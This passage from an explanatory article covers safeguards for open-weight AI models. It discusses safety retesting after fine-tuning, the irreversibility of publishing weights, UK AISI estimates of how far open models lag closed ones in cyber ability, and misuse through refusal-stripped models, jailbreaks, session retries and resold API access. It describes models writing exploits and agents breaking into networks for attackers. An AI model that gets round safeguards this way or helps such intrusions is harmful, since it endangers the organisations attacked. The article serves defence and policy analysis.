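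Vassilev and colleagues also advise developers to treat the model as an untrusted component and limit the harm its output can do. For instance, a customer-service chatbot might need to look up one customer's order, but not the whole database. This precaution works against both prompt attacks and internal attacks because it doesn't depend on how the attacker gained control. It does little when the text of the answer is itself harmful.

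Deployers should repeat their safety tests after every fine-tune, including their own, since harmless training data can also weaken refusals. If a retrained model refuses all of 300 plain harmful requests, the deployer can be 95% confident that it would answer fewer than about 1% of similar ones. The tests should also include known attacks, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every plain request but simple jailbreaks still worked on it. Harmless requests should be included too, to check that the model is still useful. The deployer can then sign the version that passed and allow its servers to load only signed versions.

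### Deciding before the weights are public

None of these checks can protect a model once its developer publishes the weights. UK AISI points out that developers then permanently lose the ability to monitor users, ban them, improve the safeguards on every copy or withdraw the model. Before publishing, developers need to decide what they would accept if someone removed every safeguard.

That means testing a version without refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and setting the limit on dangerous abilities before seeing the results. A developer whose model exceeds the limit could keep it on its own servers, remove dangerous knowledge from the training data of the next version, or delay publishing the weights. A developer that never intends to publish the weights faces the same question, because someone might steal them.

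Delay can be useful even if other developers eventually publish equally capable models. UK AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders anticipate a dangerous ability and when attackers can use it. During that time, companies can repair vulnerable software and governments can prepare. The buffer shrinks as training methods improve, because building a model with the same abilities becomes cheaper.

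UK AISI estimates that leading open-weight models now trail closed ones by four to seven months in cybersecurity, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. It tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026. On 70 tasks testing specific skills, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On a simulated attack on a company network, it matched Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November. The institute considers the seven-month estimate less certain because it had fewer simulated networks than tasks.

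Two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability the institute had seen. If open-weight models had followed with the same lag, they would have caught up between August and November. The institute warned that its results could not be used to predict whether they would. Even so, a defender who planned on having more than seven months would have taken a considerable risk.

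### Misuse of open models

Models without safeguards are easy to obtain. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safeguards removed. The site forbids models designed for breaking into systems or writing malicious code, but removing refusals doesn't necessarily break that rule. In early October, Hugging Face took down an edited version of GLM-5.3 that its creator had openly marketed for cyberattacks. Similar models remained, and the company didn't explain why it treated them differently.

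The number of models doesn't show how many people misuse them. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the edit just turns a model into "an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, agreed that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves but said that mass distribution still creates obvious risks. The available models are capable enough for misuse to matter. In September, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. In a separate test, GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request after Anthropic had removed the model's safety restrictions.

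Evidence of actual misuse has also grown. On November 24, officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Johnson (2026) reports in the CyberScoop article *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that victims in several sectors suffered outages or intrusions. The attackers combined "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" with software written for security testing, which lets an AI agent search for weaknesses and exploit them.

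Resellers sell access to hosted services, so unlike with open models, the provider's filters may still be running. But the provider sees the reseller's account rather than the attacker's, and that account may carry requests from many customers, which makes suspicious patterns harder to interpret. Johnson doesn't say how many attacks used open models and how many used resold access, so the NCSC's statement doesn't show how much of the rise was due to open weights.

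It also doesn't show that attackers are editing weights. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference in November that the safeguards on older open models such as DeepSeek's are easy to overcome. At worst, Loui said, an attacker can start a new session and try again. UK AISI had a similar experience when DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused a few of its test tasks. Retrying takes little effort, and nobody can suspend the account of someone who runs the model privately. Many attackers therefore have little need for an internal attack, even though they have access to the weights.

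Low prices make it easier for an attacker to keep trying. At the developers' advertised prices, a long run on one of UK AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek didn't get as far as the other two, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

Experts disagree about how much skill an attacker still needs. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, concluded that open models speed up the work of experts but can't run fully automated campaigns on request. Loui described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the hacker chose the target and simply asked the model to find a way in. The agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes. This was one break-in rather than a whole campaign, and Johnson doesn't name the model.

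Closed models can also be misused. Lawfare describes a report on a single hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies in partly automated attacks. Investigators learned about the attacks from the hacker's working files, which were on a compromised machine used to launch them.

According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, NCSC officials said that none of the weaknesses exploited were new and that the tools gave typical attackers no new capability. They said the attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that ordinary security measures could have prevented nearly all of them. Automated attacks on this scale also generate a lot of activity, so the target may be able to detect one in its own records even if nobody has a record of the prompts.
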